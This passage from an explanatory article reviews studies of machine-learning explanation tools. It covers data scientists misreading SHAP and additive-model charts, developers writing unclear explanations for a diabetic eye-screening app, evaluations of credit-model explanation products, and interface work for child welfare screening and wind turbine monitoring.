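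People shown these nonsensical charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and they did not rate the model as significantly less ready for use. About two thirds of all survey respondents rated its readiness above the middle of the scale. Some explained that the performance figures looked good or that the charts made sense. A few invented explanations for odd patterns, including one who suggested that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets.

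The survey also asked what the axes of the charts represented. The score axis was the important one, because it gives the size of each input's contribution. The researchers sorted the answers by how well they described it:

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one input's effect | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
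| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People who repeated the title may have understood more than they wrote, so the share with a correct idea could be higher than the top two rows show. But about half the answers were wrong. Many who answered wrongly thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers in the data. For the loan model, this would be like taking the −3 for Applicant A's missed payments to be her total score.

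Confidence predicted performance better here than in several of the studies in the previous section. People who felt surer that they understood the charts also did better on four multiple-choice questions (a correlation of 0.49). But those questions tested whether people could read the charts, for example by asking which input the tool ranked third in importance, and people with rearranged charts did just as well. Someone could therefore be rightly confident that she had read a chart correctly and not notice that it made no sense.

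Data scientists with more machine-learning experience tended to read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though this analysis was not planned in advance. In the planned comparison of the tools, people read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and with less effort. That may be a reason to prefer a model that can be drawn exactly, although the tools differed in both their charts and the models they explained.

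The results also make tutorials seem less promising as a remedy, because participants in both parts of the study had one and most survey participants still couldn't describe the score axis.

*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis done at the Dutch bank ING, describes a similar study of the same two kinds of tool, with ten people in the main exercise. These data scientists also sometimes failed to use the tools fully. But when they found the charts unclear, they often became suspicious of the explanations, the data and the model, and some wanted to consult colleagues in other roles before trusting what they saw. Two of the 11 people whom Kaur's team watched had also lost faith in their tool. So unclear charts don't always lead to too much trust, but both studies were too small to show which reaction is more common.

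### Who gets to see explanations

The loan officer in the running example may be an unusual user. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), researchers interviewed about 30 people from about 20 companies and non-profit organisations on whether and how they used explanations. Fiddler Labs, which makes explanation software, also led about 20 interviews with technology and finance teams that didn't yet use any.

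*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), a report on a follow-up workshop, draws on those interviews. It concludes that explanation techniques mainly help developers find faults in their own models, and that much of the research has yet to reach end users or regulators. The interviews are about seven years old, and chat assistants may have changed the situation since then.

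If developers are the main users, they will often have to produce the explanations that everyone else sees. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this. In a graduate course on machine learning and software engineering, 124 participants, most with some experience as software engineers or data scientists, designed explanations for a phone app that screens people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Each spent about eight hours making web pages that explained the system in general and two of its diagnoses.

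Each participant also received one of six versions of a policy to follow. In the short versions, a single sentence called for explanations that were "clear, timely, and accessible". The long versions added a checklist, which required language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. Some versions also gave a purpose, either respect for people's dignity or better cooperation between people and AI.

The researchers judged whether the results met the requirements:

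| Requirement | Share that met it |
|---|---|
| Evidence of the model's accuracy | 82% |
| Explanation of individual diagnoses that an expert could follow | 68% |
| Description of the system and the model's role | 61% |
| Explanation that was clear and accessible to end users | 2% |

Most participants (81%) said their explanations were for medical staff, and about half (48%) said they were for patients, so the failure wasn't due to a misunderstanding about the audience. Nearly everyone still supplied a picture of the eye with highlighted areas, and many gave no instructions for reading it. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. One of the few who did better compared the software to a helpful friend who sorts pictures.

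The checklist made people more likely to include particular facts, such as the model's limitations and how to report harm, but made no detectable difference to clarity. The headings on a model card may have the same weakness, since they remind a developer to cover a topic but can't make the entry understandable. The stated purpose of the policy also had little effect, except that people asked to support cooperation with AI mentioned limitations more often.

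Most participants also did not recognise the problem in their own work. Thirty-one claimed to offer evidence that their language was clear enough, but the researchers agreed with only two of them. Few thought to test an explanation on a user.

The researchers did not show the explanations to nurses or patients either. They judged the explanations themselves, and they acknowledge that their knowledge of the field may have made them more critical than ordinary users would be. The course may also have influenced the results, since it concentrated on technical methods and included a practical session on Anchors, the method that 63% then used. Professional developers of medical devices would also know more about their users. Even so, 2% is so low that the result would still be poor unless the researchers' judgement was very inaccurate.

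Abba Omar and colleagues recommend that students test their explanations on an end user, or at least on a chatbot playing that role. The chatbot would catch some jargon, but it could also falsely reassure students, because language models gained far more from explanations than people did in Hong and Roth's test.

### Credit tools, child welfare and wind turbines

Lenders already buy commercial explanation tools, partly because they must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. A research project with Stanford's business school evaluated credit-model explanation products from seven technology companies, along with several open-source tools. It considered their use in producing the reasons for individual rejections and in finding which factors in a model lead to different predictions for different demographic groups.

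An evaluation like this tests what the tools produce, not what people conclude from it. For the loan model, a tester could check whether the reasons given to Applicant B matter to the decision by changing his income or missed payments and running the model again. Removing both missed payments would get him approved, and so would an income of 5. A tool that listed neither would fail. But even if a tool passed, he might misunderstand the letter it sent him, and the test wouldn't show whether a loan officer who read the same reasons would notice a mistake by the model. A bank needs to know that the reasons are right before it tests whether people understand them.

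Some researchers have studied a workplace before designing a tool for it. Zytek's MIT doctoral thesis, *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (2025), describes work with child welfare staff who screen reports of possible harm to children. Zytek observed how staff made decisions, first without a model and then with one, before developing an interface and testing it in simulated screening sessions.

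One lesson from this work is that an explanation should show inputs in a form that people recognise. For example, a bank's software might convert an income of 40,000 into −0.5, meaning half a standard deviation below average, before passing it to a model. An explanation that gave Applicant A's income as −0.5 would be accurate but confusing. Zytek built Pyreal, a program that produces explanations using more familiar inputs.

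The thesis also describes Sibyl, a general system for building such interfaces, and its use with the energy company Iberdrola to monitor wind turbines. One of the models predicted brake pad failures. In a simulated case study, participants spent most of their time on summaries of the predictions and on exploring individual ones. They also rated the usefulness of each screen. The average counted "did not use" as zero, so if four out of ten people used a screen and all rated it 5, it would score 2. A screen that few people used cannot score highly, even if those few liked it, but the score still measures only opinion.

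Simulated sessions with the intended users are closer to real work than a test screen shown to online volunteers, but the decisions have no real consequences. Zytek lists a formal evaluation of the tools in deployment as future work. Such an evaluation would be difficult because in fields such as child welfare, the results of a decision are hard to measure and can take years to become clear.
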